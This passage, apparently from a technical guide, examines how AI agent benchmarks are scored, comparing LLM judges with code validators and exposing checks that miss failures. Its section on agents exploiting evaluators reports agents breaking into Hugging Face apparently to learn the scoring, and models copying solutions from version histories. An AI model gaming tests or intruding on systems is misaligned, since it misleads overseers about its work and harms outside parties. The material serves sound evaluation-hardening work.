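- **Majority voting.** Asking the same model three times and taking the majority verdict raised coding scores by 0.4 to 3.3 points. There was usually little further gain after five votes, and the gains on research reports were about one point at most.

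The smaller differences may be due to chance. If the subset has the same share of unmet criteria as the full benchmark, it has only about 29 for coding, or roughly seven per type, and changing the verdict on one of them would move the overall score by almost two points. The large losses from batching are much harder to explain by chance.

Voting removes random errors but not consistent ones. If the judge is correct with probability p each time, and its votes are independent, the majority of three is correct with probability

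P = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Taking the majority of three independent votes raises accuracy to 90% for a judge that is right 80% of the time on a criterion, but lowers it to 22% for one that is right 30% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B was usually wrong on about a fifth of the coding items. Its overall score rose slightly with three votes, but with nine it fell to 3.6 points below the single-vote score.

Different models' mistakes overlap little, so a vote among them could correct errors that one model makes consistently. In LiveMCPBench, however, a vote among ten models agreed with people 77.89% of the time, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 alone. At least one of the ten was right in 97.89% of cases, but the weaker judges could outvote the better ones. A few judges that each do well on labelled runs seem a better choice than a large panel.

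### Shortened records

Long trajectories are expensive to judge, and many systems shorten them before anyone evaluates the run. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured what this does to verdicts. They took 2,203 cases from four benchmarks, had seven models judge the original records, and then removed evidence in three ways:

- They combined several steps into one larger action. Judges lost 31.0% of the verdicts that had been correct.
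- They treated part of the run as the work of a second agent and showed only its result. Judges lost 30.9%.
- They replaced an early part of the history with a marker. Judges lost 20.3%.

A lost verdict means the judge gave the wrong answer or none. The proportion of each depended on the judge's instructions. The next table shows the losses when the researchers combined steps, as a share of the verdicts that were correct on the original record.

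| Instructions | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Give a verdict directly | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| First identify the evidence and decide whether it is sufficient | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| Do this, then review the verdict | 9.4% | 39.9% |

A missing verdict is often better than a wrong one, because a developer can retrieve the full record or ask a person. The rows are not strictly comparable, because each method started with a different set of correct verdicts.

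Restoring the missing evidence recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts and caused errors in 5.2% of those that had stayed correct. In a smaller test, asking again with the same shortened record recovered 23% to 33% of the lost verdicts, while restoring the exact evidence recovered 74% to 83%. Missing evidence was therefore the main cause, but some of the loss came from judges giving inconsistent verdicts. On one benchmark, many judges had a balanced accuracy below 60% even with the original record, so some of their correct verdicts were probably lucky guesses.

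The researchers also let judges request the missing steps, a limited form of tool use, but this did not consistently help. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with malicious instructions planted in the agent's data, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 3.4% of its correct verdicts when it could request steps and 6.4% when it judged directly. GPT-OSS-120B lost 55.7% when it could request steps and 15.1% when it judged directly. A judge with tools must identify what is missing, request it and still reach a verdict. When the developer knows which evidence a criterion needs, it seems safer to include that evidence from the start.

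### Five common faults

The judge's most common error in LiveMCPBench was accepting the agent's own account. In one run, the agent created the required file without obtaining the information that belonged in it, and the judge passed the run because the file existed. Mo and colleagues suggest making the judge find support for each key point in the raw tool outputs, but they did not test this. The table above offers some support for the idea, since judges that had to identify evidence gave fewer wrong verdicts, although many of their verdicts were missing. If a tool's report may be false, the judge also needs to see the final state.

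A judge that scores only the answer can also pass an agent that never used a tool. The judge in MCP-AgentBench treats specific external data in an answer as proof of tool use. An agent could therefore pass by remembering a company's founding date, or by making up a convincing one if the judge doesn't compare it closely with the reference answer. Giving the judge the tool calls and their results would let it trace each value to its source. The best evidence for this remedy comes from a programmatic validator rather than an LLM judge. Gurram's validator traced values this way and passed far fewer of Gemini 2.0 Flash's runs than three LLM judges with poor reference answers did.

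Rubrics can also change between runs if a model writes a new one each time. In the WeChat task, one agent's rubric might require a Word document while another's doesn't. Generating the rubric once, having a person correct it, and using that version for every agent avoids this problem. *Mind2Web 2* takes this approach, and a reviewer fully agreed with all 15 sampled rubrics, with minor suggestions about partial credit for two. This supports the quality of reviewed rubrics, but it does not measure how much unreviewed ones vary.

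A judge influenced by style can favour a long, polished answer or reject a correct one for its wording. In RuVerBench, Claude Opus 4.7 marked a criterion as unmet because an answer described a software filter without explicitly calling it a necessary safeguard. Bandi and colleagues argue that scoring separate claims reduces the influence of style, but they do not measure the effect. Claim coverage may also reward length, because a longer answer has more chances to mention each claim. In *Mind2Web 2*, Gemini Deep Research wrote 3,357 words per answer and scored 0.45, while OpenAI Deep Research wrote 559 words and scored 0.54. Longer answers therefore don't always win under a detailed rubric, although the two systems may differ in other ways. A more direct test would be to rewrite the same answer in several styles and see whether the verdict changes.

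Finally, a screenshot may not show the detail that matters. In a picture of a full spreadsheet, a judge could easily read 12.5 as 125, and it cannot tell whether a cell contains a formula or a typed number. The closest evidence comes from *Mind2Web 2*, where four of the judge's seven errors occurred because the relevant text was in collapsed sections of web pages. A larger screenshot would help with small print but not with collapsed text or formulas. For those, the developer should give the judge the page's full text or the cell's contents, or check them with code, which can read such details exactly, as the OpenComputer validators do.

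### Changing the judge model

A benchmark score depends on the judge's strictness as well as the agent's work. Mo and colleagues rescored the same LiveMCPBench runs with a second judge, Qwen2.5-72B. Some of the success rates were:

| Agent | DeepSeek-V3 as judge | Qwen2.5-72B as judge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.95% | 77.89% | −1.06 |
| GPT-5 | 52.63% | 51.58% | −1.05 |
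| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.42% | 37.89% | −10.53 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 44.21% | 31.58% | −12.63 |

The rankings stayed similar, but a new agent that scored 40% with the second judge would appear worse than GPT-4.1 Mini, which scored 44.21% with the first. If the second judge scored both, the new agent would be more than eight points ahead. Subtracting a fixed amount from the old scores would not correct this, because the change differs so much between agents.

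Stronger judges also give different scores. Bandi and colleagues scored 20 models with three judges, and each model's pass rate varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points depending on the judge. Claude Opus 4.7 came second with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, third with GPT-5.4 and fifth with Claude Opus 4.6. Bandi and colleagues recommend naming the judge and fixing its version, since an update under the same name can have the same effect as switching to a new model. The prompt and the rubric need fixed versions too. Developers who later replace the judge can keep results comparable by rescoring all the stored runs with the new one.

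## Finding out what the checks miss

An evaluator can work exactly as its developer intended and still give wrong verdicts, because it ignores part of the task. Evaluator coverage is how much of what a task requires, and of the ways to meet or miss it, the checks take into account. A developer can measure it with four numbers:

- requirement coverage, the share of the task's stated requirements that at least one check tests;
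- acceptance, the share of known valid solutions that the evaluator passes;
- rejection, the share of known wrong outcomes that it fails;
- checkability, the share of planned tasks for which the developer can write a reliable check.

Acceptance and rejection resemble recall and specificity, but they are measured on solutions and mistakes invented for the test. They show which cases the checks get wrong but give little indication of how often real agents produce those cases. Checkability describes the whole benchmark. OpenComputer's developers, for example, dropped 17 tasks that their code could not reliably check.

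### A GitHub task with nine requirements

In one MCP-Universe task, the agent sets up a code repository on GitHub. Luo and colleagues print the full instructions, which contain nine requirements:

1. There is a repository named ai-code-reviewer.
2. It has three branches (parallel versions of the project's files) named main, feature-analysis and feature-integration.
3. The main branch has a README file with a given text.
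4. The main branch has a .gitignore file, which lists files to leave out of version control, with an exact given text.
5. The feature-analysis branch has a file named code_analyzer.py with given code.
6. The feature-integration branch has a copy of train.py from another project's public repository.
7. A pull request, which is a proposal to merge one branch into another, would merge feature-analysis into main.
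8. The pull request has a given title.
9. It has a given description.

The paper also includes the code for one of the benchmark's checks for repository tasks. The code requests the repository's branches from GitHub and passes the run unless the request returns an error or a required branch name is missing from the list. This tests requirement 2 and, indirectly, requirement 1, since a repository that does not exist has no branches to list. Requirement coverage is therefore 2/9, or 22%.

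The next table applies the branch check, on its own, to some possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Correct verdict | Branch check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent meets all nine requirements | Pass | Pass |
| It meets them all but uploads the files in a different order | Pass | Pass |
| The feature-integration branch is missing | Fail | Fail |
| All three branches exist but contain only an empty README | Fail | **Pass** |
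| code_analyzer.py is in main instead of feature-analysis | Fail | **Pass** |
| train.py contains code that the agent made up | Fail | **Pass** |
| There is no pull request | Fail | **Pass** |
| The pull request would merge main into feature-analysis | Fail | **Pass** |
| The agent does nothing, but an earlier run left a repository with these branches | Fail | **Pass** |

(Wrong verdicts are in bold.)

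The check accepts both valid solutions but rejects only one of the seven wrong outcomes. MCP-Universe combines several checks per task, so the other six could still fail another check. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-5 passed an average of 60% of the checks on each task but completed only 44% of the tasks. When a run must pass every check, each missing check removes one way to fail, so these gaps can only raise the score.

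More checks for the GitHub task could read each file from its branch, compare train.py with the original, and inspect the pull request's source, target, title and description. These checks could also reject good work. For example, many text editors add a line break at the end of a file, and a strict comparison would fail a README with that extra line break, even though the task asks for "exact" content only in the .gitignore file. The developer should therefore measure how often good work is accepted again after adding each check.

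### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues compiled their Agentic Benchmark Checklist from their own experience, known faults and good practice in 17 benchmarks, most of them taken from large AI companies' model announcements between January 2024 and March 2025. The checklist covers task validity and outcome validity. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve each task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. A benchmark that lets the agent open a file containing the answers fails this test. Outcome validity means that the evaluator passes a run exactly when the agent has done the task, which isn't the case if, for example, a text search accepts an answer that lists every candidate.

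The checklist also has 13 items on reporting, such as whether the developers estimate the effect of known flaws. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The checklist's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues), gives the percentage of applicable items that each benchmark satisfied:

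| Benchmark | Type of task | Outcome validity | Task validity | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Security challenges | 100 | 100 | 69 |
| MLE-bench | Machine learning competitions | 100 | 90 | 92 |
| GAIA | Questions for a general assistant | 100 | 60 | 54 |
| OSWorld | Desktop tasks | 67 | 80 | 46 |
| τ-bench | Customer service | 50 | 100 | 46 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 50 | 100 | 31 |
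| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming jobs | 50 | 80 | 54 |
| BIRD | Database queries | 50 | 60 | 46 |
| WebArena | Web tasks | 50 | 40 | 46 |
| KernelBench | Programs for graphics chips | 0 | 80 | 54 |

Every checklist item counts equally, so these percentages are a poor guide to how wrong a benchmark's scores are. SWE-Lancer satisfies twice as large a share of the task validity items as WebArena, yet an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer without solving any task, because it could access and change the tests. By contrast, the faults in WebArena's answer checks overstate performance by at most 5.2%. The checklist is more useful for finding faults than for measuring their effects, which the developer has to do separately.

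Zhu and colleagues did this for CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit real-world vulnerabilities in web applications. One check counted an attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database log, even if the command had never run. This overstated performance by 32.5%. Another check relied on contact with a server that only a successful attack should reach, but agents could connect to it directly. Fixing this lowered success rates by 10%.

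Together, the corrections reduced the overestimate by 33 percentage points. The separate figures add up to more than that, probably because an agent needs only one successful attack to pass and some runs benefited from both faults.

### Passing by doing nothing

Some τ-bench tasks are impossible on purpose. For example, a customer may ask for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the ticket and refuse. The correct final database then matches the starting one, so an agent that does nothing also passes. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% that a GPT-4o agent passed. An agent that outputs the whole database passes 40%.

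This makes an overall score hard to interpret. Suppose 38 of 100 tasks are impossible and an agent passes 50 overall. If it passed all 38 impossible tasks, it solved only 12 of the 62 possible ones, or 19%. If it failed all 38 by making changes it should have refused to make, it solved 50 of the 62, or 81%. Reporting separate scores for possible and impossible tasks would distinguish these cases. For the impossible tasks, the evaluator could also require evidence that the agent refused properly, such as a record that it looked up the ticket and told the user why it refused.

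An agent can also pass without acting on a feasible request, as in the τ²-bench run where it never returned the customer's two orders. Vaghasiya and colleagues note that the task's criteria never explicitly required a return. An agent that did nothing would probably have passed too, so testing the task with one before release could have exposed the problem.

### Five tests before release

A developer can find many of these gaps without running a capable agent. The table shows how five tests would work for the GitHub task.

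| Test | What to try | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Stop immediately | Fail |
| Give every answer | Put every file in every branch and open pull requests in both directions | Fail |
| Break a correct solution | Complete the task, then undo one requirement at a time | Every version fails |
| Use different correct routes | Create the feature branches before or after adding the README | Every version passes |
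| Use random input | Create branches and files with random names and contents | Fail |

The do-nothing test is easy to run, but few benchmarks report it. Of the ten benchmarks Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA reported something comparable, the results of a search engine. They ran the test on BIRD themselves, and the agent scored 0%, as it should. When a do-nothing agent passes a task, the developer should find out why. The task may be deliberately impossible, the starting state may already satisfy the checks, or data from an earlier run may not have been cleared.

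An agent that gives every possible answer can expose checks that test only whether the right answer is present, because it will pass them. In the GitHub task, this agent would put code_analyzer.py in both feature-analysis and main, and it would pass a check that covered only feature-analysis. For a question with a short answer, it would paste in every name or number on the page.

The most direct way to test whether an evaluator rejects incorrect solutions is to break a correct one and run the evaluator on it. Software developers call a similar method mutation testing. With nine requirements, the developer needs at least nine broken versions, one for each requirement, and any version that passes points to a missing or weak check. Some of the faults should be small, such as one wrong character in the .gitignore file. To test whether an LLM judge relies only on the agent's own account, the developer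 can break the repository and leave the agent's confident closing message unchanged.

Running different correct solutions through a check measures how often it accepts correct work. An automatic solver is a good start because it proves that the task is possible, but four of the ten benchmarks did not have one. If the developer wrote the check from the solver's result, the two will match by design, so a pass is weak evidence that the check would accept other correct solutions. A better test is to have someone who has not seen the check complete the task in their own way.

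Random input matters most when the agent writes a program. KernelBench compares the agent's program with a correct one on random numbers, but this works only if the numbers affect the result. One of its tasks uses the function

f(x) = max(0, x − 2)

If all the random numbers lie between 0 and 1, the correct result is always 0, so a program that ignores its input and returns 0 passes. Including numbers above 2 would expose it. KernelBench also varied only the numbers, not the size of the input or its arrangement in memory.

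Zhu and colleagues had the model o3-mini look for flaws in a sample of generated programs and write new test cases, which people then checked. They ran these tests on a larger published set of programs and found that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points.

These five tests find only the faults that their author thinks of, so the checklist also recommends looking at outliers in a pilot with real agents. An easy task that capable agents always fail may be impossible, and if they pass hard tasks but fail easy ones, the hard tasks may have a shortcut. The directly reachable server in CVE-Bench was found this way, because agents kept passing the same attack in trial runs.

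### Software tests that check too little or too much

SWE-bench gives an agent a bug report from an open-source Python project and asks for a patch, a code change that fixes the bug. The agent never sees the tests that check its patch. Some fail on the original code and should pass after the fix, while others confirm that the rest of the program still works. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a set of 500 of these tasks that software engineers reviewed.

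Even reviewed tests can miss an obvious case. Zhu and colleagues describe a task about fitting a curve to data with missing values. The test removes x and y from the same rows, so it never tries a row in which only one of them is missing. One agent's patch dropped the missing values from each column separately and passed. Suppose the data are:

| Row | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | missing |
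| 3 | missing | 20 |

Only the first row is complete, so the only usable point is (1, 10). The patch would keep 1 and 3 from the first column and 10 and 20 from the second, creating a point (3, 20) that is not in the data. A test with one missing value would have caught the fault, because the columns would then have different lengths and the patch would stop with an error.

According to research that Zhu and colleagues cite, agents passed about 5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with patches that did not fix the problem. This was enough to make 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. (Their appendix gives 40.9% for the affected share of the leaderboard, but it seems to have swapped the figures for SWE-bench Verified and another version of the benchmark.)

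OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, mainly for two other reasons. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow, requiring details of the solution that the description never mentioned. In one, they imported a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix failed if it used any other name.
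- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking features that the description did not ask for. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a patch that fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% is a share of the audited tasks, which included only those that were difficult for o3. It amounts to 82 tasks, so if no others had faults, about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks were faulty.

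The second reason was that models had seen some of the tasks and solutions during training. OpenAI examined three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of certain tasks or their original patches. Narrow tests make this problem worse, because a model that has memorized the original patch can use the names the tests expect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the researchers considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included an option that was needed to pass the tests but was not explicitly requested in the description.

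OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew this recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher examined these and found 200 broken tasks, while a separate group of engineers found 249. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the true share could be higher.

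The engineers judged tests that check too little to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-based review. These faults may be especially easy to miss because they let faulty work pass, and the automatic filter relied partly on records of failed attempts.

A project may reject a patch even if it passes good tests. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones. To adjust for this strictness, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted rate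 of 50%.

After this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than the automatic test scores. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The five models in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better. The models studied also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after a review.

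This gap is larger than the tests' error rate because the maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which SWE-bench is not meant to measure. Only the patches they rejected for not solving the problem or for breaking other code are false passes. Those are the rejections that matter to a reader who wants to know whether a bug is gone, but both kinds probably matter to a project deciding whether to use an agent.

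METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that many tests reject correct solutions, but the samples were very different. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model repeatedly failed, where faulty tests should be common, while METR's small sample included failures by older models that may simply have been wrong. Maintainers also reject working code for its style, so they would miss some of the correct fixes that the tests rejected.

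### Agents that exploit the evaluator

Most of the false passes described so far could happen by accident. An agent can also exploit the evaluator instead of doing the task, especially if its training rewarded high scores. A validator is vulnerable if the agent can access its tests, its reference answers or the records it reads. A judge is vulnerable because it reads text the agent wrote, which can contain false claims or attempts to influence the verdict. The checklist includes an item on whether the judge can resist such input, and WebArena's judge did not satisfy it.

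In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's August investigation found that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

The most important defence is to keep grading outside the agent's reach. The evaluator should start only after the agent has stopped, and run in a separate environment with a clean copy of the tests. It should read the final state through its own connection, using an account the agent cannot access. Two of the ten benchmarks Zhu and colleagues assessed, SWE-Lancer and KernelBench, did not fully isolate the agent from the tests or correct results.

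The agent's working environment must also not contain the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. The tests were right to pass those runs, because the copied patches fixed the bugs. The fault was in task validity, since a model could pass without working out the solution.

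Hidden checks make it harder for an agent to pass without doing the task. A developer can hide the test cases during a run, as SWE-bench does, or keep a whole set of tasks private, as BIRD does. But the task must still state every requirement. The hidden tests that required the name `get_annotation` rejected correct work because the task didn't give that name. Hidden checks also become less useful once they are public and models train on them, so a benchmark needs new ones from time to time.

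Finally, someone should read a sample of the runs that pass. If a fraction f of passes are false, the chance that a random sample of n passes contains at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of passes are false, a random sample of 10 passes has a 40% chance of including at least one false pass, and a sample of 59 has a 95% chance. The reviewer also needs the full trajectory and the final state to recognise a false pass.

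A developer with less time can start with the most suspicious runs, such as very short ones and successes on tasks that most agents fail or that reviewers consider impossible. GPT-5.2's 31 unlikely successes were among the first signs that led OpenAI to investigate what its models had seen in training.

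## How well each kind of evaluator agrees with people

Developers measure how often an evaluator errs on real runs by having people judge a sample and comparing their verdicts with the evaluator's. In the studies that do this, neither programmatic validators nor LLM judges always agree more closely with people. On web tasks, code and the best LLM judge agreed with experts about equally often, but when they erred, code mostly rejected successful runs and the judge mostly accepted failed ones. On desktop tasks, code did clearly better, partly because the developers had picked tasks that code could check.

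### Running the comparison

The sample of runs that people review should resemble the runs that the evaluator will score, so it needs several agents and both passes and failures. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, for example, reviewers read 20 runs from each of five agent configurations. Sampling from a single agent is risky because a judge has more chances to make mistakes when an agent often announces success too early.

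A developer may want to review as many passes as failures even if one is rarer. This is efficient, but the results then need weighting. Suppose an evaluator passed 400 of 1,000 runs and failed 600, and reviewers read 50 of each. They confirm 40 of the passes and 45 of the failures. Precision is 40/50, or 80%, and needs no correction. Recall does:

- true successes among the passes: 400 × 40/50 = 320
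- true successes among the failures: 600 × 5/50 = 60
- recall = 320 / (320 + 60) = 84%

The raw counts would have given 40/45, or 89%, because each reviewed pass stands for 8 runs and each reviewed failure for 12.

Reviewers should see everything relevant to the task, including the final state, but not the evaluator's verdict. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a way to measure how much seeing the verdict affects reviewers. They practise on 10 runs with known labels, label new runs on their own, and then read the evaluator's reasoning and decide whether they endorse it. The reported agreement should be based on the labels they gave on their own. Endorsement may be higher because the reasoning can reveal details the reviewers missed, but also because it can persuade them to accept a wrong verdict.

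In benchmarks with a simulated user, it helps to collect a second label for whether that user behaved plausibly, since an agent can fail because the user gave it bad information. The reviewers in *MM-ToolSandBox* record this label.

At least two people should label part of the sample independently, because their agreement limits what any evaluator can achieve. In the largest study of web agents, described below, two experts agreed on 89.3% of the runs that both labelled. If each errs independently with probability e, they disagree with probability

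2e(1 − e) = 0.107

which gives an e of about 5.7%. A perfect evaluator would then agree with a single expert only about 94% of the time.

Reviewers usually settle disagreements by discussing them or letting another person decide. The developer should keep the labels from before the discussion, because they are the only evidence of how clear the tasks were. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) has people label each step of a run. A second person labels the steps before seeing the first person's work, and comparing the two sets of labels shows how reliable they are. The developer should also report the number of unclear runs, because leaving them out makes an evaluator look better.

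The most useful result to publish is the table of four counts (correct passes, false passes, correct rejections and false fails), since readers can calculate every other measure from it. Agreement alone can be nearly meaningless. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares a code check with an LLM judge, not with people, on whether tool outputs support an agent's answer. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs, but kappa was only 0.09. The code accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%, so chance alone would produce agreement of

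0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 = 75.4%

The same figures imply that the code rejected about 60% of the few answers the judge accepted. This is hard to reconcile with the study's conclusion that passing the code's test is a minimum requirement for the judge to accept an answer.

### Code and judges on web tasks

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, compared both kinds of evaluator with experts on 1,302 runs by four web agents. The tasks came from WebArena, VisualWebArena, AssistantBench (questions that need the live web), WorkArena (short office tasks on the ServiceNow platform) and WorkArena++ (longer ones). Six experts read the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and could open the website itself if they were still unsure. They recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it did anything that could have unwanted side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop.

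Lù and colleagues set aside 196 runs for development and used the other 1,106 to score 12 judges and the benchmarks' official rule-based checks. GPT-4o, reading the text of the final page, had the highest precision of any judge. The counts, agreement and kappa in this table are calculated from the precision, recall and success rates they report.

| | Rule-based checks | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
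| True successes passed | 165 of 295 | 245 of 295 |
| True failures passed | 32 of 811 | 106 of 811 |
| Precision | 83.8% | 69.8% |
| Recall | 55.9% | 83.1% |
| Agreement with experts | 85% | 86% |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Success rate it reports (experts: 27%) | 18% | 32% |

The rules and the judge agree with experts almost equally often but make opposite mistakes. The rules marked 130 successful runs as failures, for instance because they required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and the agent gave the park's name in a sentence. The judge passed more than three times as many failed runs as the rules did. The rules are therefore the better filter for collecting successful runs to train on, but the judge gives the better estimate of the overall success rate, partly because its errors offset each other.

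None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest recall, at 89.8%, with a precision of 64.3%. The quality of the rule-based checks varied even more between benchmarks. On WorkArena they identified 34 of 37 successes with no false passes, while on AssistantBench they identified one of eight. The WebArena figures are for its original checks, before ServiceNow revised them.

Both evaluators also ranked agents differently from experts. On WebArena, experts put GPT-4o ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, with success rates of 42.3% and 33.3%. The rules reversed that order (25.6% and 29.5%), and so did the judge (50.0% and 52.6%), although Lù and colleagues present the reversal as a weakness of rules. The judge overrated GPT-4o by about 8 points and Qwen2.5-VL by about 19, so applying the same correction to both scores would not have restored the experts' order.

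### Precision depends on the tasks

The GPT-4o judge had a precision of 94.6% on WorkArena but only 63.0% on WorkArena++. It may seem that the judge copes badly with longer tasks, but most of the drop has a simpler cause. Precision depends on recall r, specificity s and the share π of runs that truly succeeded:

precision = rπ / (rπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

On WorkArena, agents succeeded in 58% of runs, and the judge's specificity, calculated from the published figures, was about 93%. On WorkArena++, which has longer tasks, agents succeeded in only 15% of runs. Even if recall and specificity had stayed the same, precision would have fallen to about 69%, because there were many more failed runs to pass by mistake and fewer successful ones. The judge's specificity was slightly higher on WorkArena++, at about 94%. Its main weakness there was recall, which fell from 94.6% to 55.8%.

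A precision figure doesn't apply to a new set of tasks, or to a stronger agent on the same tasks. Recall and specificity are somewhat safer to compare, although they also change when the tasks get harder to judge.

### Screenshots, page text and the agent's own account

Lù and colleagues always gave a GPT-4o mini judge the agent's actions and reasoning, but varied the evidence about the final page. The text version of that evidence was an accessibility tree, a structured description of the page's contents that browsers provide for screen readers.

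| Evidence about the final page | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Page text | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% |

All four models tested with both page text and screenshots had higher recall with page text. The effect on precision was mixed, and giving GPT-4o mini both inputs did not combine their advantages. In the last row, where the judge had no view of the page, precision was less than four points below its best value, which suggests that this judge relied heavily on the agent's own account of its actions.

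The errors Lù and colleagues describe fit this explanation:

- An agent had to open the product in the second row and second column but opened the second product in the first row. It wrote that this was the right one, and the judge believed it.
- Another agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and announced that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim.
- A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent only added it to the cart, but the judge described a purchase.
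- An agent found a travel time on the page and then reported that the task was impossible. The judge saw the time on the screen and overlooked the wrong final action.

A better view of the page could help with the first two errors but not the last, where the judge had the evidence and misinterpreted the action.

Judges were far worse at detecting side effects. GPT-4o found 92% of the runs with possible side effects, but fewer than 8% of the runs it flagged had any. No judge's precision exceeded 14%. A state check catches unwanted changes better when code can read the state.

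### Newer judges of computer use

The models in *AgentRewardBench* are now old, so its exact percentages are a poor guide to current judges. Later studies still find some of the same problems. *CUAAudit* (2026) tests five models that read both images and text, asking them to judge runs on macOS, Windows and Linux from the instruction and the final state. The best models were accurate and gave sensible confidence estimates, but all five did notably worse in more complex environments. Even strong models often disagreed about whether a run had succeeded, which means some of their judgments were wrong.

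*Let's Think in Two Steps* tests more than 13 families of models as judges of agents in web navigation, computer use and robotics. It reports that the models have a strong tendency to approve of what the agent did, which it calls agreement bias. Giving the models more computation when they judge did not remove this bias.

Judges can also be stricter than people. In *iOSWorld* (2026), four people reviewed 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6 on phone tasks, each reviewing 26 to 47. The main judge agreed well with all four (kappa at least 0.64), and its pass rates were close to theirs. Five other judges then rescored the runs. GPT-5.4 rejected 27 runs that people had accepted, about a fifth of the sample, but the others were not as strict. Larger judges agreed with people no better, and neither did judges from the same model family as the agent. On 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini, a Gemini judge did slightly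 better than one from the agent's own family.

The newest or largest model may not be the best judge, and its errors may not go in the usual direction. A developer can detect a bias as large as GPT-5.4's with a few dozen labelled runs.

### Desktop tasks with readable state

Wei and colleagues scored 120 completed OpenComputer runs with their validators and an LLM judge, and had people review the same runs. For each task, the validators and the judge used the same list of criteria.

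| | Validator | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict as people on the whole task | 113 of 120 (94%) | 95 of 120 (79%) |
| Same verdict as people on single criteria | 97.3% | 92.2% |

The gap between the evaluators is 5 percentage points for single criteria but 15 for whole tasks, because one wrong check can change the verdict on the task. If every task had the average 6.9 checks and errors were independent, the validator would get every check right on 83% of tasks (0.973^6.9) and the judge on 57%. Both did much better than that on whole tasks. Errors probably cluster in a few runs, and a wrong check often doesn't change the verdict because the agent also failed another criterion.

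The comparison partly reflects the different evidence each evaluator had. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked the steps that seemed relevant to each criterion, and looked at the screenshots from those steps. It could also request more. The validator read the application's state. If an agent typed two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring ones, the screenshots could look almost right even though the stored cells were plainly wrong. In programs that rely on a terminal, the judge saw only the lines on the screen. Giving the judge the cell contents or the full log might have narrowed the gap.

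The choice of tasks also favours the validator. Wei and colleagues left out the 17 tasks that code could not fully check, but these exclusions alone can't explain the result. Including them in proportion would add about two tasks to a sample of 120, and the validator would keep most of its lead even if it got both wrong. The earlier filtering may matter more. The team kept a proposed task only if its result was inspectable, and when filling gaps with new tasks, it gave priority to those that code could verify reliably. The 94% therefore applies to tasks that are well suited to checking by code.

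Much of the validators' lead over the judge comes from repairs to their checks. Wei and colleagues ran 450 separate calibration tasks, compared the validators' verdicts with those of an LLM evaluator, and found disagreements in 159. They attributed 76 of these to faulty checks and repaired 68. On the 120 runs that people had reviewed, the repairs raised the validators' agreement with the reviewers from 85.2% to 94.1%. Without them, the validators would have agreed with the reviewers on about 7 more runs than the judge did, instead of 18 more.

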